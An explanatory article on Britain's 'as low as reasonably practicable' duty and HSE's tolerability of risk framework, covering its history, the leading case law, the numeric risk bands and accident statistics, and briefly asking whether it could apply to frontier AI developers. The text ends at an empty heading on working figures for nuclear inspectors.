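# ALARP and the UK tolerability of risk framework, and whether it could bind frontier AI developers

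## What is ALARP, and what problem was it meant to solve?

ALARP is short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Anyone in Great Britain whose work puts people in danger must reduce the risk to this level, whether those people are employees or strangers living nearby. The duty applies to welding and running a fairground as well as to operating a nuclear reactor. It comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which uses the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP); the regulator treats the two phrases as the same test. Roughly, a company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

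The regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which advises ministers, issues guidance, inspects sites, investigates accidents and, in England and Wales, prosecutes. The person or organisation that creates a risk, which HSE calls the "dutyholder", is legally responsible for controlling it, not the inspector. This is criminal law, and courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. HSE counts over 300 convictions from its prosecutions in 2024/25. The Act sets out what dutyholders must achieve and mostly leaves them to choose how, though some especially dangerous work needs HSE's consent first.

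A company can use the "reasonably practicable" test to decide whether one more precaution is worth the money, but the test alone can't determine whether the whole activity is too dangerous to allow, or when the remaining risk is so small that attention should go elsewhere. HSE addressed those questions with the tolerability of risk framework, which sorts risks into three bands.

### Risk as a chance per year

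*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the HSE document that sets out the framework in its present form and is usually called R2P2, distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", which mean much the same in everyday English. A hazard is a thing's potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will harm someone in a stated way. Petrol is always flammable, but the risk from a store of petrol depends on how much there is, what it is kept in and who works nearby. HSE prefers to treat the storage as the hazard because a company can change the storage by keeping less petrol, using something safer or buying a better tank.

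For death, HSE states the risk as a chance per year, and it writes the number in two ways. "1 in 10,000" and 10⁻⁴ are the same quantity, with the small figure counting the zeros. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) includes a scale of familiar dangers for the general reader, with rounded averages for Britain at the time:

| Cause of death | Chance per year | As a power of ten |
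|---|---|---|
| Solo rock climbing, five hours every weekend | 1 in 100 | 10⁻² |
| Work in high-risk groups within industries such as mining | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| Traffic accident | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Fire or explosion from gas at home | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| Lightning | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁷ |

Road accidents killed over 5,000 people a year in a population of about 57 million, which is an annual risk of about 1 in 11,000. HSE compares a chance of 1 in a million to picking one particular grain out of a pound of sugar. An event with a 1 in a million chance of happening each year can still happen this year.

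Averages also mislead when most of the population is not exposed. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of 1 in 20 million is meaningless because the risk that matters is to people who hang-glide. So HSE uses individual risk, the chance per year that a hazard will kill a particular person, or a hypothetical person with a defined relation to the hazard. For someone living near a reactor or a chemical works, an analyst starts from how often each important part of the plant fails, human mistakes included. The analyst then estimates how much gas or radioactivity each failure would release, where the weather would carry it, whether the person would be indoors, and what the resulting dose would do. Adding up the chances from all the significant failures gives the person's yearly risk. HSE concedes that every such figure involves engineers' judgement, because nobody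 can be sure that the calculation covers every contingency, and its rule is to choose cautious numbers.

Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. HSE needs this measure as well because individual risk does not account for how many people are exposed. A plant in a nearly empty valley and an identical plant on the edge of a town can pose the same risk to their nearest neighbour, but only the plant near the town can kill hundreds of people in a single accident.

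### The three bands

HSE draws the framework as an inverted triangle, with risk increasing towards the top. Risks in the top band are intolerable, or "unacceptable" in the 2001 diagram. HSE rules out an activity in this band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk to a lower band or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, comparable to those that people regard as trivial in their daily lives. Risks in the middle band are tolerable, and an activity there may continue for the sake of its benefits if the dutyholder has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

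HSE changed its account of the bottom band slightly. In the nuclear document it wrote that such risks "need not claim attention". By 2001 it was pointing out that dutyholders must still take any reasonably practicable measure to reduce them, even if inspectors would not usually press for one.

HSE uses bands because it found problems with each of the three single rules it considered. Comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so it could leave a few people in great danger for as long as protecting them stays expensive. If the law guaranteed everyone a fixed level of protection, HSE thinks officials would often base decisions on unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much on them. Requiring the best available technology everywhere ignores cost, so furniture makers would have to install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. The framework is a compromise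 among these rules. Guaranteed protection governs the top band, costs and benefits dominate in the other two, and technical standards apply in all three.

### Tolerable and acceptable

HSE wrote in the nuclear document that "'tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'", and most of the framework depends on this distinction. Accepting a risk means taking it pretty much as it stands, while tolerating it means living with it because it brings some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it, and continuing to try to reduce it. HSE has in mind ordinary benefits, such as jobs, cheaper goods and a supply of electricity.

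Tolerance therefore comes with conditions, which HSE spelled out in 2001. The risk must be properly assessed using the best available scientific evidence or, failing that, the best scientific advice. The dutyholder must reduce the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically, because new knowledge or techniques can overturn an earlier decision to stop reducing it. A company that did everything reasonably practicable ten years ago may be in breach today even if it has changed nothing.

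It is harder to say who does the tolerating. R2P2 refers to a willingness "by society as a whole", but HSE adds that this does not mean everyone would agree to take the risk or to have it imposed on them. Its example in the nuclear document is a dam, which endangers the people nearby for the benefit of people who live further away. HSE concluded there that a society can settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts, and that the final judgement is not for experts alone. Calling a risk tolerable is therefore partly a political judgement, because an engineer can calculate that a risk is 10⁻⁵ a year but cannot calculate whether the people near the dam have been treated fairly.

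### From Robens to R2P2

The legal duty predates the tolerability bands. In the early 1970s the government, with support from all parties, set up a review of safety at work under Lord Robens. According to HSE's summary, the review concluded that ever more regulations and inspectors could not make work safe. It held that the main responsibility should lie with those who create the risks and those who work with them, and that the law should state general duties, leaving regulations to set more specific goals. The 1974 Act followed this plan. It also created a Health and Safety Commission, which sat above HSE and had members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. Parliament qualified the general duties with "so far as is reasonably practicable" because nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so no employer could have fulfilled an unqualified duty.

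A law that sets a general goal needs somebody to judge how much safety is enough, whereas an inspector can check compliance with a detailed rule by looking. For major industrial risks, specialists made that judgment, mostly out of public view. According to HSE, until the mid-1980s people tended to regard the extent of industrial risk as a matter for experts, many of whom thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand. Others said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussing it would just provoke objections.

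Nuclear power made that position untenable. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which then ran the power stations of England and Wales, wanted to build a pressurised water reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry into the plan from January 1983 to March 1985, according to the catalogue entry in Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. He wrote in his 1986 report that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations. He also recommended that the Board and the regulator remove the "avoidable inconsistencies" between the Board's design criteria and the inspectors' assessment principles, according to an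 account published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses reactors in place of HSE.

HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* on 4 February 1988. That March, a minister presented it to the Lords as a contribution to public discussion, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. In July, the energy secretary told the Commons that twenty-four organisations and individuals had sent in comments (Hansard, 1988). That is very weak evidence of what the public would tolerate, given that Layfield had wanted public opinion to be the foundation.

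The next reactor inquiry, at Hinkley Point, examined the document more closely. According to HSE, Michael Barnes QC largely accepted it as a clear and accurate account of the risks and of HSE's standards. HSE revised the text in 1992 to reflect the comments and both inquiries. By then it was increasingly applying the same approach to other major industrial hazards, though not always with the same limits.

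R2P2 completed the extension of the framework to every hazard within the scope of the 1974 Act. HSE issued a draft for discussion in May 1999 and the final version in 2001. By then, concerns about BSE ("mad cow disease"), railway safety and food safety had strengthened public demands to know how officials decide about risk. HSE received over 150 responses to the draft, many on behalf of several parties, and reported that most were favourable and that none had identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties.

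R2P2 explains how HSE itself reaches decisions, including what new regulations to propose. HSE warned companies that wanted to copy the method that a regulator works in a different context and usually has to consider a wider range of consequences. It also called the triangle a conceptual model, and has proposed numbers only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly the risk of death.

### The documents today

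HSE states on its regulatory approach page (as of June 2026) that the framework and its principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them. It repeats that they are not guidance for dutyholders, although some industry bodies use them to shape their own decisions. ONR (2017) also links its decisions about nuclear sites to R2P2.

The instructions for applying the test are less settled. When HSE launched R2P2, it also gave its staff guidance on judging whether an employer had reduced a risk as low as reasonably practicable, as EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* reported. An older web page, HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, lists this guidance, which ranged from the use of good practice to a checklist for cost-benefit analysis. In a notice dated June 2025, HSE said that it was reviewing these guidelines, which had barely changed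 since 2003, and it now refers readers to the National Archives for the old text. It is also turning the framework into web pages and does not intend to change the principles. Neither the new guidelines nor the new pages seem to have appeared by October 2026. In nuclear power, ministers have promised an expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the framework, according to a statement that UK Parliament published in March 2026.

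HSE has started to work on artificial intelligence, but mainly as something that employers bring into workplaces, for instance where it interacts with machinery. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, raise a different problem. Several of them publish safety policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that name the capabilities that will trigger stronger safeguards. In HSE's vocabulary a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk, because no annual probability of harm is attached to it. There is also no agreed limit on the risk that the public should have to bear from such a model, so the top band of the triangle has no lower edge. That is the main reason people interested in AI regulation have turned to the British scheme, in which Parliament imposed the duty to reduce risk in 1974, fourteen years before HSE published its first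 general account of how much risk was too much.

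## What does the law mean by "reasonably practicable"?

Parliament did not define "reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act. The phrase came from older safety statutes, and judges had worked out its meaning mostly in civil claims by injured workers and their families. *Reasonably practicable*, a chapter in a legal casebook, explains that those rulings still influence how lawyers understand the phrase in the Act, even though nobody can sue for a breach of the Act's general duties. Both leading cases are about rock falling on miners.

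### Two mining cases

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of the side fell and killed him. The side was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. The fall started at a hidden defect, a patch of hard, slippery material that did not bind to the rock around it. His widow sued the National Coal Board.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a legal charity's summary of the case, describes this as an absolute duty to which the only defence was to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. The Board argued that the sides had been strong and shown no sign of a defect, and that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which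 would cost too much.

The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1949. The Board could have worked out which roads needed support, instead of choosing between supporting all of them and supporting none. More than half of the roads already had artificial support, and the Board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support this one. The Board therefore failed to prove its defence.

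The best-known passage is Lord Justice Asquith's, which HSE quotes in its guidance to inspectors. He said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must make "a computation", weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the owner can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice, the owner is not liable. Asquith added that the owner must make the computation before the accident. In the same case, Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

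Because the disproportion must be "gross", a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory. Asquith didn't say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and his "computation" need not involve any arithmetic.

HSE has specified some of what counts as sacrifice and as risk. The sacrifice includes the cost of installing, running and maintaining the precaution, and any output lost because of it, minus whatever the company gains from it. HSE ignores a company's size and finances when it judges whether a measure is reasonably practicable. The risk includes danger to neighbours as well as staff, and outside events that the company can't prevent but whose consequences it can limit. HSE doesn't expect companies to consider hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm.

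Foreseeability was the main difficulty in the second case, *Marshall v Gotham*. The published law report, ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), records that marl, a soft rock, fell from the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a workman. The cause was slickenside, a rare smooth fault in the rock that the miners had no means of detecting. The company tested its roofs by tapping them and did not use props. Regulations made in 1938 required the company to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable.

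In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Jenkins considered an extreme version of the claimant's argument, in which an owner must install any support that engineering allows, short of making the mine unworkable, whether or not anybody has a reason to think it necessary. He imagined that the best mining engineers in the country had told an owner that a roof was perfectly secure. On this argument, the owner would have to put in useless props anyway, and would still be liable if an unforeseeable fall broke them and stronger ones had been available. Jenkins rejected the argument, saying that it cannot be reasonable to do more than appears necessary on the best assessment that anyone could make just before the accident.

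The House of Lords, then the highest court, also decided for the company, in April 1954. One of the five judges was Lord Tucker, who had sat in *Edwards*. Hidden faults caused both deaths, but in *Marshall* the company had a system for finding loose rock, and that system could not have found the fault. In *Edwards* nobody had considered the question.

In *Marshall*, Lord Reid worded the test differently from Asquith. If a precaution is practicable, he said, the owner must take it unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. Parklane Plowden's *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd*, a barristers' note on a later case, quotes his reason, which was that "men's lives may be at stake", so judges should not lightly call a practicable precaution unreasonable. His version has a strong presumption in favour of safety, but it does not weigh cost against risk or set a threshold of disproportion.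 The two versions would probably produce the same result in most cases, but a company following Asquith is likely to look for a ratio between cost and risk, while one following Reid needs a reason why taking the precaution would be unreasonable.

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

Parliament made the phrase part of the criminal law for almost every workplace. Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them, again so far as is reasonably practicable, to run their business without exposing other people to risks to their health or safety. These people can be visitors, neighbours or another firm's workers. Whether they also include people whom an AI model might harm is discussed later. Section 33 makes it an offence to fail in either duty.

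Section 40 is unusual for criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. According to Personnel Today, the defendant has the burden of proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The UK Supreme Court traces this rule to *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968), a civil case that predates the Act, in which the House of Lords held by a majority that the employer had this burden. Lord Upjohn said that the occupier must make the workplace "100 per cent safe" if that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise as safe as is reasonably practicable "to a lower percentage".

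At trial, the prosecution must therefore first make the jury sure that the company exposed somebody to a risk. The company must then show that, more likely than not, it had done everything reasonably practicable. A company with no record of having considered a precaution will struggle to show this, much as the Coal Board did.

In one Scottish case, a sheriff confused the question of breach with the question of defence. An employee of Kevin Oliphant Ltd was putting up a street lamp when it touched an overhead power line and electrocuted him. According to Swarbrick (2018), in *Health and Safety*, the sheriff acquitted the company because it was entitled to rely on the plans and on the site engineer's marking of the lamp's position. The appeal court held in 1993 that this approach was wrong. The company's failure to keep its employee safe was enough for an apparent breach, and its reliance on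 the plans could only support a defence, which the company had to prove.

### Exposure to risk

The first stage does not require an injury, so inspectors can prosecute before anyone is hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), two cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings contained bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, but nobody had caught it. The trustees were convicted under section 3 and argued on appeal that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Steyn said that the ordinary meaning of "risk" includes the idea of "a possibility of danger", and Swarbrick quotes his warning that the trustees' reading would cause "a substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

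*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned how much else the prosecution has to prove. A worker named Riley died on a farm when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in its load. The investigation never established exactly why, but it found that he was not wearing a seat belt and that nobody had given him training or a helmet or carried out a risk assessment, according to the law firm CMS's *R v Chargot*. The jury convicted two companies and a director, who had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs.

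The defendants argued that the prosecution should have had to identify particular failures, and that the jury should have had to agree unanimously on which ones it had proved. The House of Lords rejected this without dissent, according to the barristers' chambers 9SJS. Lord Hope reasoned that sections 2 and 3 impose a duty to achieve or prevent a result, so once the prosecution proves that the employer failed to do so, the employer has to explain itself. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a summary for criminal defence solicitors, adds that prosecutors can't just assert that a state of affairs existed, because defendants must have fair notice of the case against them.

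This could make almost any activity an apparent crime, since nearly everything involves some danger. Lord Hope avoided that by limiting "risk" to material risks, which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against. He said that Parliament did not have "trivial or fanciful" risks in mind and that the law does not aim at an environment that is "entirely risk free".

The Court of Appeal applied this limit in 2008 when it allowed an appeal by a headmaster, Mr Porter. A jury had convicted him under section 3 after a three-year-old boy jumped from some steps in a school playground, injured his head, caught MRSA in hospital and died. According to Estates Gazette, an expert with 30 years in health and safety said he had never known anyone question such well-constructed steps under the Act. The court allowed the appeal because the prosecution had to prove a real risk rather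 than a fanciful or hypothetical one.

SHP's *SHE 12* (2012), a trade magazine's report of a talk by the solicitor Kevin Bridges, covers two appeals, by Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia, that the Court of Appeal heard together in 2011. The court held that an accident is evidence of a risk but not proof of it, and that the prosecution does not have to prove what caused the accident. An employer can therefore commit an offence without anybody being hurt, and a death does not prove that one was committed. The courts have not set a probability at which a harm stops being "fanciful".

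### The European challenge

The European Commission thought the British wording was too lenient. A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to their work, but lets member states relax that responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances and for exceptional events. The Commission argued that these were the only permissible excuses, so the directive did not allow a British employer to plead the cost of a precaution. It took the United Kingdom to the Court of Justice (Case C-127/05).

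ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, supported the criticism. It pointed out that the clause leaves the courts to decide how far the employer's duty extends, so Britain's compliance can be checked only by reading the case law. It thought several decisions of the highest courts had moved well away from the directive.

The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It found that the directive does not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British clause fell short. Because the case failed mainly for lack of proof, the ruling is not strong support for Asquith's formula. The directive covers only workers, so the dispute did not concern section 3.

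The Lords nevertheless used the ruling in *Chargot*. Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, an automatically generated summary that should be read with some caution, lists it among the authorities for their decision. It also reports that the Lords found the reversed burden of proof compatible with the presumption of innocence under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly by analogy with earlier cases about people who choose to trade in a regulated field.

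### Lord Mance's "unjustified gloss"

The UK Supreme Court raised the most serious doubt about gross disproportion in a case about knitting factories. Mrs Baker worked in one in Nottinghamshire from 1971 to 2001. Until 1989 the noise there averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, and she lost some of her hearing. She sued under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. A 1972 government code of practice had recommended a limit of 90 decibels.

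In *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the employers by three votes to two, according to its official summary. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that safety has no fixed meaning and that judges must assess it by the knowledge and standards of the time. For most of the period, an average employer could rely on the code. Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented because they thought that by 1976 employers should have known that some workers would suffer damage below 90 decibels, and that ear protection would not have been inordinately expensive.

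At paragraph 84, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In his view, the statute required the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes the passage with approval.

On the wording alone, Lord Mance has a point. Neither the 1961 Act nor the 1974 Act contains "gross" or "disproportion"; both words come from Asquith. The language also varies in the older cases. Lord Atkin wrote "so disproportionate" in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* in 1938. If "gross" is an unwarranted addition, an employer might be able to refuse a precaution because it costs somewhat more than it is worth, as in an ordinary negligence claim.

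Lord Mance's remark carries some weight, because he was writing for the majority and Lord Saville agreed with his judgment. But the result does not seem to have depended on it. The employers won because the code was an acceptable standard at the time, and none of the four holdings on section 29(1) in the official summary is about gross disproportion. The remark therefore appears to be *obiter*, meaning that later courts may follow it but don't have to. It also arose in a civil claim under a different statute.

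Later practice has mostly followed Asquith. In *Walsh v CP Hart* (2020), a delivery worker suffered serious head injuries when he fell about a metre from the back of a lorry whose tail lift was down. The trial judge weighed the risk against the inconvenience of raising the lift and found for the employer. On appeal, Mr Justice Martin Spencer held that the judge should have asked whether raising the lift would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk, because "a mere balancing act" would water down the duty. He also found it perhaps surprising that the trial judge had called the measure impracticable, since the employer adopted it after the accident.

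*Walsh* is good evidence that the old test survives, but weaker evidence that anyone has answered Lord Mance's objection to it. Parklane Plowden's account traces the judge's reasoning through Atkin, Asquith and Reid and does not mention *Baker*. Bridges suggested reconciling the authorities by using proportion in civil law and gross disproportion in criminal law, but this doesn't fit the cases very well, because *Edwards* and *Walsh* both applied gross disproportion to civil claims.

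HSE's guidance to inspectors also requires gross disproportion. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended legislation to replace this test with plain proportionality, in terms that Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for. There would be little reason to legislate if *Baker* had already made this change.

Even if gross disproportion is the right test, the 1974 Act gives no maximum risk, price for a life or ratio of cost to benefit with which to apply it. HSE says that the courts have given little guidance and that it has no algorithm of its own. It infers from Tucker's remark in *Edwards* that the ratio should rise with the risk, but admits that no authoritative case has considered the point. Inspectors and companies have to argue about each case, and only a court can decide whether a company has complied.

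### SFAIRP and ALARP

HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as the same test, except that a charge in court proceedings has to use the words of the relevant legislation. It also reads the rules on major chemical accidents, which require "all necessary measures", as requiring ALARP.

Some Australian engineers and lawyers disagree. They say that people who work to ALARP tend to calculate the risk, compare it with a target, and stop looking for precautions once the risk is low enough. Under SFAIRP, they say, a company starts by listing every precaution it could take against a hazard, and then has to justify each one it leaves out. After a death, a court will want to know why the company didn't take a particular precaution, and the company can't answer that by citing a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 a year.

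This is a fair criticism of how some people use the triangle of risk bands, but HSE already instructs its inspectors to compare each measure with the risk it would remove, and to expect the option that leaves the least risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE also rules out accepting a significantly cheaper option that protects people less. The Australians don't reject Asquith, since their country's model work safety law lists grossly disproportionate cost among the things to consider. The disagreement is mostly about where to begin, which matters most when nobody can calculate the risk with any confidence. A company can still list the available precautions then, but it needs at least a rough idea of the danger before it can claim that one of them costs too much.

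## Where do the three bands begin and end, and why there?

HSE sets the boundaries of its three bands as individual risks of death per year, though the courts have never put a number on "reasonably practicable". In R2P2, HSE puts the upper limit of the tolerable band at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for people outside the workforce, who bear the risk "in the wider interest of society". The broadly acceptable band covers risks below 1 in 1,000,000 for both groups.

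HSE called all three figures "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", not "rigid benchmarks" for every circumstance. It was more confident in the lower boundary than in the upper one. It had no equally widely applicable criterion for the upper boundary, because an activity can be unacceptable for its effect on society even when no individual is in great danger. Accidents that could kill 50 or more people have a separate criterion. The upper boundary for workers marks what is only just tolerable for a sizeable group over much of their careers, and "fairly exceptional groups" may exceed it. Rescue crews may also enter the intolerable band for a short time to save lives.

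A worker who spent 40 years at the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from the job. Someone who lived for 70 years at the public ceiling would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of dying because of a nearby plant.

### How HSE arrived at the numbers

HSE based the workers' ceiling on the risks people in dangerous jobs already put up with. In the 1992 revision of its nuclear document, it looked at the riskier groups within risky industries, such as offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers, and concluded that around 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate, but adopted 1 in 1,000 as the dividing line because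 it seemed reasonable. It gave little separate argument for why workers should have to bear the risks they already bore.

For the public, HSE reasoned that the ceiling had to be at least ten times lower. Neighbours of a plant have not chosen the danger and earn no wages from it, and HSE had observed that people want such extra risks to be very small compared with the risks they choose. This supports a lower ceiling but doesn't explain the factor of ten. HSE compared the resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 with familiar dangers and found that it was, "as it happens", about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

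HSE based the lower boundary, a risk of 1 in a million a year, on ordinary behaviour. This is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, and HSE thought that a risk of this size, with proper precautions and some benefit, does not worry people or change what they do. In R2P2, HSE added that many activities at this level make life safer overall. Electricity, for example, kills a few people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

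Michael Barnes QC, who held the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed stricter limits, including an average of 1 in 5,000 for the workers on a plant. HSE refused to make this a regulatory standard because a company could lower the average by counting temporary staff or people who never go near the radiation. Barnes also proposed 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE interpreted this as his condition for approving one particular power station, and kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general. But it adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations because it judged that a new station could broadly achieve it.

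HSE's planning advice has a similar logic. HSE generally advises against a significant housing development near a chemical works if the risk to a hypothetical resident exceeds 10 in a million a year, which is a tenth of the public ceiling. Below 1 in a million it raises no safety objection, and in between it looks more closely at how many people would live there and how vulnerable they are. HSE reasons that refusing permission for new houses is cheap, whereas making an existing site safer is expensive. So the highest risk HSE will accept depends partly on what a lower limit would cost, even though the ceiling is supposed to apply whatever the benefits.

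### What the comparisons show

HSE ended R2P2 with tables of risks for comparison, mostly from the late 1990s. The selection below adds HSE's three limits where they fall among those risks.

| Cause of death | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| All causes, whole UK population | 1 in 97 |
| Cancer | 1 in 387 |
| **Ceiling for workers** | **1 in 1,000** |
| All accidents and other external causes | 1 in 4,064 |
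| Accidents at work, mining and quarrying for energy | 1 in 9,200 |
| **Ceiling for the public** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Road accidents | 1 in 16,800 |
| Accidents at work, construction | 1 in 17,000 |
| Lung cancer from radon gas in homes | 1 in 29,000 |
| Accidents at work, all employees | 1 in 125,000 |
| **Top of the broadly acceptable band** | **1 in 1,000,000** |
| Gas incidents | 1 in 1,510,000 |
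| Lightning | 1 in 18,700,000 |

HSE justified the bottom line by comparing it with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Deaths in old age dominate that average. According to the same tables, a girl aged 5 to 14 has a 1 in 8,696 chance of dying in a given year. An extra risk of 1 in a million would raise this by about 1 per cent, so the bottom line looks negligible at any age. An extra risk at the public ceiling, however, would raise her risk by 87 per cent.

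The comparisons also treat all deaths alike. HSE pointed out in 1992 that someone who dies of a cancer caused by radiation typically loses about 15 years of life, while someone who dies in an accident loses about 35. Counting both as one death exaggerates the danger from radiation.

### Whose risk?

Analysts usually compare these limits with the risk to a hypothetical person. HSE's three reasons are that inspectors can then act before anyone is exposed, that assessing each exposed individual would take too many resources, and that nobody could draw general lessons from the results of individual assessments. For chemicals that do harm through long exposure, analysts often assume a person in good health who works exactly 40 hours a week.

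A nuclear site might need to assess the risk to three hypothetical people outside its fence. One is a child who never leaves the nearest house and receives radiation directly from the plant. Another regularly eats the largest plausible quantity of whichever local food the plant contaminates most. The third stands at the worst spot throughout an accidental release, in the weather that gives the highest dose. If a real person is more exposed or more vulnerable than these hypothetical people, the company may have to do more.

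Whose risk is measured can matter more than where the limit is set. HSE's tables put the risk of rock climbing at 1 in 320,000 per climb and assume 20 climbs a year, which gives the average climber a risk of about 1 in 16,000 a year. HSE's earlier scale gave 1 in 100 for someone who climbs solo for five hours every weekend. The estimates come from different sources, but most of the 160-fold gap is presumably due to the difference between the two kinds of climber.

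An average can hide a few people in great danger. Suppose a site has 990 office workers with a risk of 1 in a million and ten tank cleaners with a risk of 1 in 200. The average is about 1 in 20,000, well below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, yet the cleaners face five times that ceiling. HSE's own example is domestic gas, where the national average is below 1 in a million but some landlords skip the safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk. HSE responded by prosecuting where appropriate and publicising the need for annual checks.

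Fixing the hypothetical person's hours also closes a loophole. Otherwise, an employer could replace the tank cleaners every few weeks, which would keep each person's annual risk low while leaving the tank as dangerous as before.

HSE is less explicit about whether the limit covers one hazard or everything a person faces. In 1992, it applied the public limit to the risk "from any single large scale hazardous plant", so all the dangers of one plant count together, including its routine emissions and possible accidents. Two neighbouring plants would seem to have separate limits, so a person living between them could face a risk of 2 in 10,000 without either operator exceeding its limit. For workers, ONR interprets the limit as covering risk from all sources, radiation or otherwise.

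### How often the ceiling binds

HSE conceded in R2P2 that "these limits rarely bite", and the latest accident figures support this. HSE (2026) provisionally counted 126 worker deaths in accidents in Great Britain in 2025/26, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers, compared with a limit of 100 per 100,000.

| Group | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Chance per year | Distance below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
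| Ceiling for workers | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 8.09 | 1 in 12,400 | 12 times |
| Waste and recycling | 5.47 | 1 in 18,300 | 18 times |
| All industries | 0.37 | 1 in 270,000 | 270 times |

These figures are also averages, and they hide differences within each industry. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports that, over five years, self-employed people died at about three times the rate of employees, and workers aged 65 and over at four times the rate for all ages. Even so, a group of farm workers would need a fatal injury rate 12 times that of farming as a whole to reach the ceiling.

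The count also leaves out some of the people most likely to be near the ceiling. It excludes accidents to workers travelling by sea or air, so it probably misses most deaths among the fishermen and helicopter pilots whose risk HSE put above 1 in 1,000 in 1992. It also excludes deaths from disease. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, about a hundred times the number of fatal accidents. Dividing those deaths by today's workforce of some 34 million gives about 1 in 2,600 a year, but today's workers do not face that risk, because many of the deaths result from exposure decades ago. Past workers in the dustiest trades, however, may well have been above the ceiling without anyone calculating it.

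HSE gives two reasons why the upper limits rarely matter. First, it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. Second, a hazard dangerous enough to breach them usually alarms the public too, and this concern often plays the larger part in deciding whether to allow the hazard.

HSE cites no probabilities when it explains why the law has banned certain things as too dangerous. Regulations of 1967 prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns from a solid into a vapour, and older rules banned pottery glazes containing raw lead. HSE kept both bans because safer alternatives existed and the effort needed to control the risk would have been disproportionate. This is close to an argument from reasonable practicability.

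British safety law therefore relies mostly on the duty to reduce risks that are already below the ceiling as far as is reasonably practicable. A farm where the risk is 1 in 12,000 is well inside the tolerable band, so an inspector who wants a guard on a machine has to argue that fitting it is reasonably practicable. The ceiling still has some influence within the band, because HSE expects companies to accept costs more disproportionate to the benefit as the risk gets closer to the ceiling.

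### Working figures for nuclear inspectors

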